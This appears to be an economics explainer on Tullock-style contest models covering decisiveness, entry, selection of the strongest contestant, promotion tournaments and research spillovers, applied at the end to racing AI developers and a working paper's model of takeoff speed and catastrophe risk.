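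Reducing the prize for both sides is a safer way to reduce waste than making a small cut in r, which can increase it. In the Tullock function, the share of the prize lost to effort doesn't depend on the prize's size, so halving the prize halves the effort at every r. A tax that takes half the profit from whichever firm wins a licence would do this.

Häfner and Nöldeke acknowledge that their result can be read as discouraging, because without details of how a contest works, theory predicts almost nothing about how much contestants will gain or lose. A government therefore cannot infer that a race is wasteful merely because several firms are competing for the same prize.

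### When more contestants can enter

Low decisiveness makes a contest more profitable for those in it, which gives others a reason to join. Richard Posner argued in 1975 that newcomers would keep entering until total spending equalled the value of the prize. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* stresses that his argument relies on a strong assumption of free entry.

To see how free entry affects the case for a low r, suppose the prize is worth 1, all contestants are equal, and each pays an entry cost of 0.05 before choosing its effort. Contestants enter as long as they expect to cover that cost.

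| Decisiveness r | Contestants who enter | Total effort | Total entry costs | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Lowering r from 1 to 0.5 reduces effort but brings in six more contestants, so total spending doesn't change. A pure lottery wastes nothing when there are two fixed contestants, but here entry costs add up to the whole prize. If the number of contestants stays at four, the same cut in r halves their combined effort from 0.75 to 0.375, and total spending falls to 0.575. An organiser who wants the savings from a low r may therefore have to restrict entry or rely on it being too expensive for most newcomers.

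A newcomer's strength matters too, especially in a decisive contest. Suppose two contestants value the prize at 1 and 0.5, and a third who values it at 1 joins them. In an all-pay auction, total effort jumps from 0.375 to 1 because the leader now faces an equal. In a raffle, it rises only from 0.333 to 0.5.

Removing a contestant can have a similar effect. Michael Baye, Dan Kovenock and Casper de Vries showed in 1993 that a politician who wants lobbyists to spend more in an all-pay auction may do best to exclude the one who values the prize most. If three lobbyists value a prize at 1, 0.4 and 0.39, excluding the first raises total spending from 0.28 to about 0.39, because the other two value the prize almost equally. Fang found that this principle does not hold in the raffle, where the same exclusion lowers spending from 0.33 to 0.20. A government that restrains only the leader in a highly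 decisive race may therefore make those behind it compete harder.

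## Balancing effort against picking the strongest contestant

A political party wants its strongest candidate to win the primary, but it also wants the rivals to save money for the general election. The organiser of a sports qualifier wants the best athlete to qualify, but also wants everyone to try hard, because intense competition attracts spectators and sponsors. Because they want different amounts of effort, the party and the organiser need different levels of decisiveness.

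### Why selection favours more decisiveness

Sahm's *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* shows that when two unequal contestants face the same rule, the stronger one's chance of winning rises with r up to 2 and is constant beyond that. At low r, the stronger contestant always exerts 1/ω times as much effort as the weaker one, so its odds of winning are (1/ω)^r. Increasing r in this range may raise or lower both efforts, but their ratio stays the same and has more effect on who wins. At higher r, the weaker contestant sometimes stays out, and does so more often as r approaches 2.

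With ω = 0.5, the formulas give:

| Decisiveness r | Stronger side's chance of winning | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.182 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.333 |
| 1.18 | 69% | 0.375 |
| 1.38 | 72% | 0.416 |
| 1.5 | 74% | 0.397 |
| 2 or more (all-pay) | 75% | 0.375 |

Even an all-pay auction often picks the weaker contestant, because both sides randomise their effort. The stronger side wins with probability 1 − ω/2, which is 90% when ω = 0.2 but only 55% when ω = 0.9. Picking the weaker contestant matters less when the two are nearly equal, because they value the prize almost equally.

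### A good winner at little cost

A designer who wants both a strong winner and little effort should choose either a low r or an all-pay contest. In the table, effort is the same at r = 1.18 as in the all-pay contest, but the stronger side wins 69% of the time at r = 1.18 and 75% of the time in the all-pay contest. At every r between 1.18 and 2, effort is higher than in the all-pay contest and the stronger side wins less often. With ω = 0.2, the range to avoid is wider, from about 0.46 to 2. At r = 0.46, the stronger side wins 68% of the time, compared with 90% in an all-pay contest with the same effort.

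When ω = 0.5, the two aims don't conflict once r reaches 1.38. The formulas imply that total effort in this range equals (1 + ω) times the weaker side's chance of winning, so anything that makes the weaker side less likely to win also reduces effort.

Sahm leaves open which end a designer should choose, because that depends on how much a better winner is worth. Let W be the extra benefit when the stronger side wins instead of the weaker one, in the same units as effort. If W is fixed, the best choice is always one of the two extremes, a pure lottery or an all-pay contest, because each further gain in the stronger side's chance of winning adds less effort as r rises from zero. With ω = 0.5, raising that chance from 50% to 51% adds about 0.022 to effort, while another percentage point near r = 1 adds about 0.017. So if the first point is worth the added effort, the later points are too.

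The all-pay contest beats the lottery when

W > ω(1 + ω) / (1 − ω)

The right-hand side is 0.3 when ω = 0.2, 1.5 when ω = 0.5 and 17.1 when ω = 0.9. A lottery is therefore almost always better when the contestants are nearly equal, because finding the stronger one takes a lot of effort and gains little.

Often a better winner is beneficial only because it values the prize more, so W = 1 − ω. The all-pay contest is then better than the lottery only if ω is below one third. In the earlier example, the licence is worth $100 million to one firm and $50 million to the other. With a lottery, the winner values the licence at $75 million on average and nothing is wasted. An all-pay contest raises that average to $87.5 million, but the firms use up $37.5 million competing, which leaves $50 million. If the licence is worth only $20 million to the second firm, the lottery yields $60 million and the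 all-pay contest yields $80 million.

A low but positive r makes sense for a designer who needs the stronger side's chance of winning to meet some minimum. For example, with ω = 0.5, giving the stronger side a 60% chance requires an r of about 0.58 and results in effort of 0.21.

### A good winner and a lot of effort

A designer who wants both a strong winner and high effort should never set r below the level that produces the most effort, because that would worsen both. Raising r above that level makes the strongest contestant more likely to win but reduces effort, by an amount that depends on how unequal the contestants are.

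When ω is below about 0.28, total effort falls slowly at first as r rises past the point where effort peaks. With ω = 0.2, raising r from 0.96 to 1.16 increases the stronger side's chance of winning from 82% to 87% and reduces total effort by only 3%. The drop is sharper when the contestants are closer in strength. With ω = 0.5, moving from r = 1.38 to an all-pay contest adds less than three percentage points to the stronger side's chance and reduces total effort by 10%.

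Handicaps don't resolve this conflict, because the stronger side wins no more than half the time under the handicap that draws out the most effort.

A designer who has only a noisy test could instead repeat it. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) models two contestants who compete in several battles at once, with the prize depending on how many each wins. Its formulas show that with ω = 0.5 and r = 0.5, giving the prize to whoever wins at least two of three battles raises the stronger side's chance from 59% to 63% and total effort from 0.182 to 0.265. Total effort would be almost exactly the same in a single contest with r high enough to give the stronger side a 63% chance.

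### When contestants choose their own risks

So far the designer has controlled how much luck affects the result, but contestants can also add luck. A fund manager who expects to lose to better rivals can buy volatile shares, and a laboratory that is behind can bet everything on a long shot.

In *Risk Taking in Selection Contests*, Hvide and Kristiansen (2000) study contestants who choose only how much risk to take. The highest output always wins, so the rule is as decisive as possible. Contestants are either strong or weak, and nobody knows the others' types. A strong contestant who plays safe always beats a weak one who plays safe. Either type can gamble instead, which produces the highest output if it succeeds and the lowest if it fails.

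In the main example, half of all potential contestants are strong, and a gamble succeeds 25% of the time for a strong contestant and 20% for a weak one. With two contestants, everyone plays safe, and a strong contestant wins whenever at least one is present, which is 75% of the time. Adding a third raises the chance that a strong contestant is present to 87.5%, but weak contestants start to gamble, and the chance that a strong contestant wins falls to 66.5%. (The working paper prints 48.5%, but the individual winning chances it reports imply 66.5%.) With unlimited contestants, everyone gambles, and a strong one wins only 56% of the time.

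A stronger pool of contestants can cause the same problem. If 60% of potential contestants are strong instead of 50%, the weak ones gamble even when there are only two contestants, and the chance of a strong winner falls from 75% to 74.4%. Fang and Noe (2018), in *Less competition, more meritocracy?*, likewise find that lax standards or a restricted pool of candidates can improve selection, because contestants take fewer risks.

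These models change the number of rivals or the standard they must meet, so they don't measure the effect of changing r. But they weaken the claim that a more decisive contest is always better at picking the strongest contestant. That claim assumes contestants can't respond to a more accurate rule by making their results more random.

Contestants' attitudes to risk also affect who wins. *Contests as Selection Mechanisms* (2017) predicts that in a Tullock contest with a large enough prize, a less able contestant who is less averse to risk can win at least as often as a more able but more cautious opponent. A laboratory experiment confirmed that lower risk aversion can make up for lower ability. A designer who wants to select the most able contestant may therefore select a less cautious one instead.

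### Evidence from promotions

Firms face the same conflict when they use promotions both to motivate staff and to choose managers. In *The Limits of Meritocracy*, Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy (2018) ask how accurately a firm should rank its workers. If the workers are equally able and each extra unit of output is harder to produce than the last, a perfectly accurate ranking lowers total output without making the workers better off. If their abilities are very unequal, a perfectly accurate ranking discourages the weak workers and makes the strong ones complacent. In an example with three degrees of inequality, perfect accuracy maximized output only at the middle one.

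Morgan and colleagues measure output, not who gets promoted, so their results show how accuracy can reduce output but not how much it improves promotion decisions. The results do suggest that accuracy is least worthwhile in a firm that hires rigorously. Workers at each level of such a firm are similar, so it has little to gain from ranking them more exactly and may lose output by trying. Morgan and colleagues note that some technology companies promise not to use their detailed data on employees for this purpose. They also discuss Dutch universities that filled oversubscribed courses by a lottery in which better exam grades improved an applicant's chances. Such a lottery turns away some of the best applicants, but it may keep weaker pupils studying and stop strong ones from coasting.

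The order of matches also affects effort and selection. *Incentives vs. Selection in Promotion Tournaments* (Höchtl, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2011) finds that total effort is highest when similar contestants meet early, while selection is best when unequal contestants do. Suppose two strong and two weak workers compete in a knockout, and a strong worker beats a weak one two times in three. If the strong workers meet in the first round, the final always has one strong and one weak worker, and a strong worker wins the tournament 67% of the time. If each strong worker first meets a weak one, both strong workers can reach the final, and the figure rises to 74%. The paper's experiment supported its predictions. *Incentives and Selection in Promotion Contests* (Stracke, Höchtl and colleagues, 2015) compared one-round with two-round contests and also found that whichever structure did better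 on effort did worse on selection.

Favouring the early leader may avoid this trade-off. If the abler of two workers wins any single comparison 60% of the time, a manager who promotes the winner of one comparison is right 60% of the time. A second comparison on equal terms doesn't help. If the same worker wins again, the decision stays the same, and if the other wins, the score is level and the manager has to guess. Meyer (1991), in *Learning from Coarse Information*, showed that the manager should bias the last comparison in the leader's favour. The trailing worker can then win only by doing clearly better, which is strong enough evidence to overturn the earlier result.

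Favouring the early winner in a later contest can also increase effort. In *Biased Contests and Moral Hazard* (Meyer, 1992), two identical employees compete twice, and this tilt weakens their incentives in the second contest but strengthens them by more in the first. *Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2026) studies selection and effort together and finds one case in which the same tilt is best for both, when the workers don't know which of them is more able and the difference in their ability is tiny compared with luck. The drawback is that a lucky start then has lasting effects on a career.

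A firm can also stop relying on promotion alone to both motivate workers and select the most able. Kräkel and Schöttner (2008) show that adding bonuses to a promotion tournament improves selection when the firm can't observe its workers' ability.

### When the best racer is the wrong winner

In the formulas, the strongest contestant values the prize most or can exert effort most easily. Neither quality guarantees that it will use the prize well. Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, found that firms promote their best salespeople even when other observable traits better predict who will manage well. The data covered some 40,000 sales workers at 131 firms, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Peter Principle Tested* (2019). When a top seller became a manager, the new subordinates' sales tended to fall, as NBER's *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly*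 (2018) reports. The firms may have been making a mistake, or they may have accepted worse managers because the hope of promotion made everyone sell more.

The same mismatch could arise between AI developers. Suppose two developers value the market equally, but one spends half its budget on safety testing, so each unit of progress costs it twice as much. This careful developer is the weaker contestant, with ω = 0.5. It wins 50% of the time at r = 0, 33% at r = 1 and 25% in an all-pay contest. If a careful winner has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident and a careless one has a 5% chance, the overall risk rises as the contest gets better at selecting the stronger contestant, from 3% at r = 0 to 3.7% at r = 1 and 4% in the all-pay contest.

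If a government wants less effort and a careful winner, a pure lottery would be best for both goals. A smaller cut in decisiveness, from an all-pay contest to r = 1.38, would raise the careful developer's chance of winning only from 25% to 28%, and it would also increase total effort.

Whether selection is harmful depends on why the leader is ahead. If it leads because it skips tests, a decisive contest rewards carelessness. But a leader with better researchers or cheaper computing power has no particular reason to be less safe, and may have more money to spend on precautions.

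Lowering r can never give the careful developer more than an even chance of winning, but a handicap in its favor can. At r = 1, counting its effort four times would let it win two-thirds of the time, with total effort unchanged at 0.333. A public agency awarding a contract could approximate this by giving extra points for safety work, but nobody can apply such a weight to customers' choices.

A government could instead require both developers to do the same testing, so that either would be a careful winner. Testing would then double the cost of progress for both, but they would be evenly matched. At r = 1 the higher cost outweighs the closer match, and total effort on progress falls from 0.333 to 0.25. In an all-pay contest, total effort rises from 0.375 to 0.5 because the closer match matters more.

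## Working out which feature of a race a policy would change

Compulsory safety tests, like those in the last example, change both the cost of progress and the developers' relative strength, and these two changes push effort in opposite directions. A government cannot set r directly, so it has to work out which features its policy would change before it can predict whether developers will slow down.

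### Six features a policy can change

Effort depends on decisiveness (r), the gap between winning and losing, relative strength, the cost of effort, the number of contestants, and spillover (φ). Spillover is the fraction of one contestant's research that also advances its rival. The table changes one feature at a time. Every row except the one on relative strength starts from two equal contestants with r = 1, a prize of 1, and no spillover.

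| Feature | Policy that might change it | Change | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Rules that let customers switch easily to a later product | r falls from 1 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.25 |
| Gap between winning and losing | A tax on the winner's profits | Gap falls from 1 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.25 |
| Relative strength | Aid for the weaker developer | ω rises from 0.5 to 1 | 0.333 to 0.5 |
| Cost of effort | A tax on computing power | Cost doubles for both | 0.5 to 0.25 |
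| Number of contestants | Help for new entrants | A third contestant joins | 0.5 to 0.667 |
| Spillover | Compulsory publication of research | φ rises from 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.167 |

Many policies belong in more than one row. For instance, public grants of computing power can lower costs, strengthen the weaker developer and bring in new competitors.

The prize affects how much contestants spend only through the gap between what the winner and the loser get. In *A generalized Tullock contest* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2010), the winner gets W and the loser gets L. At r = 1, each of two equal contestants spends (W − L)/4. If the winner gets 1 and the loser still has a business worth 0.4, each spends 0.15, compared with 0.25 if the loser gets nothing.

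How much each firm spends also depends on who bears the cost. If a firm borrows to pay for research and would go bankrupt if it lost, it repays the loan only if it wins. Chowdhury and Sheremeta show that each firm then spends a third of the prize instead of a quarter. Their formula also implies that each side spends 0.4 of the prize if a government refunds half of the winner's costs, as it might when it buys a weapon after a competition between prototypes.

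Raising costs for only some contestants may achieve little. *Networks in Conflict* (König, Rohner and colleagues, 2017) fitted a contest model to the fighting of 80 armed groups in and after the Second Congo War. In its simulations, arms embargoes that made fighting more expensive for some groups were generally ineffective, because other groups fought more. The Tullock function produces a milder effect. If three equal contestants compete at r = 1 and the costs of one double, that contestant drops out. The other two each raise their effort from 0.222 to 0.25, but total effort still falls from 0.667 to 0.5.

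### Sharing in both directions

Suppose two equal developers must share part of their research. The derivation below, like the one for one-way leakage, applies the Tullock function directly and does not come from a published paper, though published models provide a check. If x1 and x2 are what the developers spend, their effective efforts are

e1 = x1 + φ·x2 and e2 = x2 + φ·x1

and the first developer's chance of winning is e1^r / (e1^r + e2^r). When both effective efforts equal e, one more unit of effective effort adds r/(4e) to a developer's own chance, and one more unit for the rival takes away the same amount. Spending one more unit raises the developer's own effective effort by 1 and its rival's by φ, so it adds r(1 − φ)/(4e) to the chance of winning. The developer keeps spending until this gain, multiplied by the prize V, equals the cost of 1. Since e = (1 + φ)·x, each developer spends

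x = r·V·(1 − φ) / (4(1 + φ))

Sharing therefore reduces spending by as much as multiplying r by (1 − φ)/(1 + φ) would. At φ = 0.5 that factor is one third, and each developer's spending falls from 0.25 to 0.083 when r and V are both 1. But each developer benefits from half of the other's work, so effective effort falls only by half, from 0.25 to 0.125. A government that tracked only research budgets would overestimate how much it had slowed progress.

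König and colleagues provide the closest published check. In their model, fighting by a group's allies adds to its strength, just as a rival's shared research does here. For two allied groups at r = 1, their general solution reduces to the same formula. As the model predicts, groups in their data fought less when their allies fought more. This is evidence that contestants ease off when someone else's effort helps them, although war is a distant comparison for AI research.

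At r = 1, the first developer's chance of winning can also be written as

p1 = φ/(1 + φ) + [(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)]·x1/(x1 + x2)

With φ = 0.5, each developer gets a third of the prize whatever it spends, and the two compete in an ordinary raffle for the remaining third. So sharing has exactly the same effect as narrowing the gap between winning and losing. Chowdhury and Sheremeta's formula also gives spending of 0.083 when the winner gets 2/3 and the loser gets 1/3.

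This version of the formula also covers developers of unequal strength. With ω = 0.5, sharing half of all research cuts each side's spending to a third, which brings the total to 0.111. Cutting r to a third would bring it to 0.123, so for unequal developers, sharing research is only roughly equivalent to lowering decisiveness.

Partial sharing does little to reduce spending when the race is very decisive. If the highest effective effort always wins, the developer that spends more is still ahead after both have shared the same fraction of their work. Only complete sharing then makes a difference, and without it equal developers together still spend the full value of the prize on average. Sharing half of all research lowers total spending from 1 to 0.5 at r = 3, but only to about 0.92 at r = 5.5.

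Sharing can also offset the effect of a new entrant. With φ = 0.5 and r = 1, total spending stays at 0.167 when a third equal developer enters and shares on the same terms. Without sharing, the third developer's entry would raise the total.

### Leakage in one direction

Sometimes only one side's research reaches the other, for example because one developer publishes and its rival doesn't. Suppose developer A's work leaks to developer B, both value the prize at 1, and r = 1. A's chance of winning is

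pA = xA / ((1 + φ)·xA + xB)

Call the denominator S. One more unit of spending by A raises its chance by xB/S², and one more unit by B raises B's chance by xA/S². Both gains must equal the unit cost of 1, so the two developers spend the same amount x. S is then (2 + φ)·x, and

x = 1 / (2 + φ)² and pA = 1 / (2 + φ)

At φ = 0.5, each developer spends 0.16, and A wins 40% of the time and B 60%. A spends less because part of its work helps B, and B spends less because it gets some of A's work free.

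| φ | Spending by each, two-way | Effective effort of each, two-way | Spending by each, one-way | B's effective effort, one-way | A's chance, one-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.188 | 0.198 | 0.247 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.231 | 36% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 33% |

When only A's work leaks, A slows down much more than B, which benefits from the leak. At φ = 0.5, A's effective effort falls by 36% and B's by only 4%. A government worried mainly about A's safety might accept that, but if B is the more careless developer, the leak barely slows the one the government should worry about. B also has an advantage as long as it withholds its own work, so each side is tempted to withhold.

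### When shared research does more than change the odds

In both derivations, shared research helps a rival win a prize of fixed size. It may instead arrive too late to affect who wins but still be useful, for example if the loser can build the winner's published methods into other products. Chowdhury and Sheremeta model this with a benefit to each side for every unit the other spends, β1 if it wins and β2 if it loses. At r = 1, each side spends

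W / (4 − β1 + β2)

With W = 1, a benefit of 0.5 that goes only to the loser reduces spending from 0.25 to 0.222. If it goes only to the winner, spending rises to 0.286, and if it goes to both, spending doesn't change. *Contests with Rank-Order Spillovers* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 2009) solves a similar model for contests in which the highest effort always wins. In that model, average spending per side also falls if only the loser benefits, from 0.5 without spillovers to 0.43, and rises to 0.59 if only the winner does. Both reductions are small compared with the fall to 0.083 when shared research affects the odds, so a publication rule reduces spending much more if the research reaches rivals before the race is decided.

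Sharing can even speed up progress when the prize isn't fixed. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models two firms that do research to cut their production costs and then choose how much to sell. Each firm benefits from its own research and a fraction of its rival's. For one set of values, raising that fraction from 0 to 0.5 reduces each firm's own research by 22% but increases its effective research, which includes what it gets from its rival, by 17%. A firm with lower costs can sell more and attract new customers, so it gains from research even when its rival gains too. AI developers profit from a growing market as well as from beating one another, so the fixed-prize formula probably overstates how much sharing would slow them.

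A joint research programme differs from compulsory sharing because the firms also set their research budgets together. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, with the same values and complete sharing, firms that do this carry out nearly three times as much research as firms that set their budgets separately, because they take into account how each firm's research benefits the other. A government that pushed developers into a common laboratory to calm a race might therefore speed up research, unless it also limited the budget.

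Spillover depends partly on what developers are working on. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, a correction to their earlier paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) note that basic research usually spreads more easily than work on a specific product, and that rivals can use each other's results more easily when products are standardised. A publication rule may therefore produce a high φ for general training methods but a low φ for engineering specific to one product.

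The Tullock function also allows only one of the two ways a leader's extra effort can affect the side that is behind. In *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, Sorokin and Matros (2026) call the effect suppression if it makes each further unit of the trailing side's effort less effective, and empowerment if it makes each further unit more effective. They suggest that strong patents produce suppression, because a leader's research gives it more exclusive control, while weak patents and large spillovers can produce empowerment. The Tullock function implies suppression whatever the value of r, and at r = 1 adding a spillover doesn't change that.

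Sorokin and Matros use a different contest success function, which allows both suppression and empowerment, and find that equal contestants exert the most effort when suppression is moderate. If suppression starts out very strong, a policy that weakens it could therefore increase effort at first, even between equals, whereas under the sharing formula such a policy always lowers effort. In their model, publishing information about contestants' costs lowers expected effort under suppression and raises it under empowerment. The model treats the whole legal and technical environment as a single number, so it can't be used to tell which case describes AI. But their results do mean that a government shouldn't rely on the sharing formula alone to predict whether a policy will raise or lower effort.

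### Helping the weaker side

A government that wants to make a one-sided race fairer might help the weaker developer hire researchers or buy chips. Like the handicaps described earlier, this help can increase total effort.

At r = 1, raising ω from 0.5 to 1 makes the two contestants equal and lifts total effort from 0.333 to 0.5. Two equal contestants put in r/2 between them, so the government would also have to cut r to 0.67 to keep total effort at 0.333. If ω rises only to 0.8, total effort rises to 0.444, and cutting r to about 0.75 would offset the increase.

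Sharing can improve the weaker side's chances by as much while reducing effort. The next table starts from ω = 0.5 and r = 1 and uses the same methods as the derivations above.

| Policy | Weaker side's chance of winning | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0.333 |
| Raise ω to 0.8 | 44% | 0.444 |
| Both sides share half their research | 44% | 0.111 |
| Raise ω to 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Only the stronger side shares half its research | 50% | 0.188 |

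The last two policies give the weaker developer the same chance of winning, but total effort is more than two and a half times as high under levelling as under sharing. Sharing makes each unit of the stronger side's spending less effective at keeping it ahead. Levelling doesn't reduce what either side gains from trying harder, and it brings the sides closer together, so extra effort has more influence on the result.

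These totals measure work rather than spending. If the weaker developer lags because its costs are twice as high, removing that disadvantage raises total spending from 0.444 to 0.5, a smaller increase than the rise in work.

Weakening the leader instead can reduce total effort, as the compulsory safety tests did at r = 1. Reducing the weaker side's costs can also leave that side worse off when contestants' efforts affect one another's payoffs, as *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) shows.

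### Telling decisiveness from the size of the prize

Two equal contestants who share nothing each spend r·V/4. A government that sees each contestant spend 0.25 can't tell whether r = 1 and the prize V is 1, or r = 0.5 and V is 2. Each would also spend 0.25 in a more decisive race where research already leaks, with r = 3, V = 1 and φ = 0.5.

The same tax would halve spending in all three cases, but the effect of other policies would depend on the case. Suppose officials believe that r is 1 and introduce rules to lower it to 0.5. Spending falls by half if they are right, but it doesn't change if r was already 0.5 and the prize was larger than they thought.

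The mistake can be worse when contestants are unequal, because a smaller prize always lowers their effort, but a cut in r can raise it.

Gan's model of AI developers has the same problem. The share of compute that developers put into research determines only the product of contest sensitivity (κ) and the prize's share of the industry's final value. Gan's κ of 0.075 assumes that the prize makes up half of that value. If it made up a quarter, κ would have to be 0.15 to fit the same research share, and a one-year lead would multiply a developer's odds by about 6 instead of 2.5. If it made up three quarters, κ would have to be 0.05, and the same lead would multiply the odds by about 1.8. In the model, halving either κ or the prize's share reduces research from 50% of compute to about 8%.

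Records of who wins can separate the two, because the size of the prize affects how much contestants spend but not how a given pair of efforts turns into odds. In the Tullock function,

r = ln(odds of winning) / ln(ratio of efforts)

If firms that outspend a rival two to one win two thirds of the time, r is 1. If they win 59% of the time, r is 0.5. Estimating r this way requires many contests between firms with different budgets, since equal budgets produce even odds at every r. It also requires that little research leaks between the firms, because leaks bring the odds closer to even and make r look lower than it is. The race to build the first AI that surpasses human scientists will happen only once, so a government would have to estimate r from earlier product launches and assume that a lead will be worth about as much in that race as it was in those launches.

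## What models of AI development predict when decisiveness falls

No one can yet estimate decisiveness from past launches, so predictions about how lowering it would affect the AI race have to come from models. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman began this line of work in 2016 with a model of a race in which developers give up safety for speed. Gan applies the difference form of contest to three equal developers and calculates how much a lower contest sensitivity (κ) would slow them and reduce the risk of catastrophe. In this model, halving κ adds almost a year to the race, but the result depends heavily on how dangerous Gan assumes fast development to be.

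### How speed affects a developer's payoff

The model covers a takeoff period, from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research. Gan holds the safety share at 5%, so the developer chooses only how much of the remaining 95% goes to capability research. Income from customers doesn't count toward a developer's payoff, so its only reason to limit capability research is the danger of moving fast.

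With the baseline values put into Gan's formula, a research share of x gives a takeoff period, in months, of

T = 12·log2(1 + 1.83·√(0.5/x))

At x = 0.5, this is 18 months. Halving x to 0.25 lengthens it only to 22.1 months. The increase is small for two reasons. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, and compute doubles every six months, so a slower developer does its later research with far more chips.

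Each month of the takeoff carries some hazard of catastrophe, which rises with capability and the speed of progress and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, an H of 1.39 means a probability of 75%.

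A catastrophe at one developer ruins all of them. If none happens, each has a business worth B, and one also wins a prize worth Π. With a chance p of winning, a developer's expected payoff is

e^(−H)·e^(−rT)·(Π·p + B)

Here r is a monthly discount rate, not decisiveness. It measures how much less a developer values a payoff that comes a month later, and Gan sets it at 0.25%.

### What makes a developer accept another month

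Let V be the amount by which H would fall if every developer took one month longer. When all three developers put half their compute into research, V is 0.083 (8.3%), so the extra month would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

If only one of N developers takes the extra month, H falls by just V/N, because that developer causes only one Nth of the hazard. Against this, the developer has two losses to weigh:

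- **Discounting.** Its payoff comes a month later, which costs it r.
- **Worse odds.** Its chance of winning falls by κ·p·(1 − p). Equal developers each have p = 1/N, so the fall is κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying by Π and dividing by the expected stake, Π/N + B, turns this into a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + N·B) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

The developer accepts the extra month if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the hurdle that V must reach:

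V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

In Gan's baseline, each developer's business is worth 1 and the prize is worth 3. The prize is half the industry's value of 6, and each of the three developers has an expected value of 2. With κ at 0.075, a month's delay lowers a developer's chance of winning by 1.7 percentage points, which reduces its expected value by 0.05, or 2.5%. Adding discounting and multiplying by three gives a hurdle of 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

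The hurdle for a rule that slowed all three developers together would be only r, or 0.25%, because nobody's odds of winning would change and the full fall in H would count. Of the difference, 0.5 percentage points arise because each developer ignores the danger it creates for the other two, and the other 7.5 points come from the contest.

### Lowering contest sensitivity

Gan calculates the equilibrium at several values of κ. The effect of a one-year lead follows from κ.

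| Case | Odds multiplied by a one-year lead | Research share | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ doubled | 6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Baseline κ | 2.5 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| κ halved | 1.6 | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| κ = 0 | 1 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | – | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Halving κ lowers the hurdle from 8.3% to 4.5%. Research falls by much more than half, because V changes slowly at high research shares and doesn't drop to 4.5% until research has fallen to about 8% of compute. In a Tullock contest between equal contestants, halving decisiveness would only halve their effort.

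Doubling κ has a smaller effect in the opposite direction. The hurdle rises to 15.8%, which V never reaches, so developers put all their compute except the safety share into research. Because they were already using half their compute for research, the takeoff ends only 3.4 months earlier.

The tiny research shares at the bottom of the table are still a lot of compute. After 69 months of doubling every six months, a developer's compute has grown almost 3,000-fold, so 0.06% of it is more than the developer's entire stock at the start. These slow cases therefore depend on compute continuing to grow at that rate for years.

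Removing the contest lowers the risk by 63 percentage points, compared with 69 for a common rule. But the gain is much smaller if developers already take full account of the hazard their own research adds, as strict liability might make them do. They then use 3.1% of their compute for research and the risk is 33%, so removing the contest lowers it by only another 27 points. The two causes of racing, the contest and the hazard developers ignore, multiply each other because a developer that counts only a third of the danger gives everything it gains from speed three times as much weight relative to that danger.

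Other policies in the model have effects similar to halving κ. The best common rule that delays arrival by no more than 12 months puts research at 7.7% and the risk at 47%. With two developers instead of three, research is 11% and the risk is 53%. Restraint by one developer achieves less. If it cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk is still 57%.

### Publishing every finding at once

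Publication could do more than remove the contest. Gan considers an ideal form of open source, in which every developer publishes each capability finding immediately. All developers work from the same knowledge and finish on the same date, however much each contributes. No one can get ahead, so the contest part of the hurdle disappears.

Full publication also removes the part due to ignored danger. A developer's research now brings forward everyone's arrival and raises one shared hazard in the same proportion, so the developer weighs the whole danger against the gain from an earlier payoff, as under a common rule. The hurdle falls to r, and the developers slow to the coordinated pace, with an effective research share of 0.06% and a takeoff of 69 months.

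Complete sharing ended all spending in the sharing formula for a fixed prize. But in Gan's model, developers keep doing a little research even then, because they still want their payoff sooner.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases would fall short. A finding released late gives its discoverer a head start, which restores part of the contest. At the baseline κ, a three-month head start multiplies the odds of winning by 1.25. Developers can also keep some research private and use it to get ahead. Finally, published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

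Gan doesn't calculate the effect of partial or delayed publication. The model therefore supports the claim that complete and immediate sharing would slow a race among these developers, but it can't show how much of the slowdown would remain if developers waited six months to share.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

The 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan uses them as a scenario and doesn't claim to have estimated either. Because Gan chose κ to fit an assumed research share, the model can't prove that the contest makes real developers hurry. The working paper has not been reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked the output.

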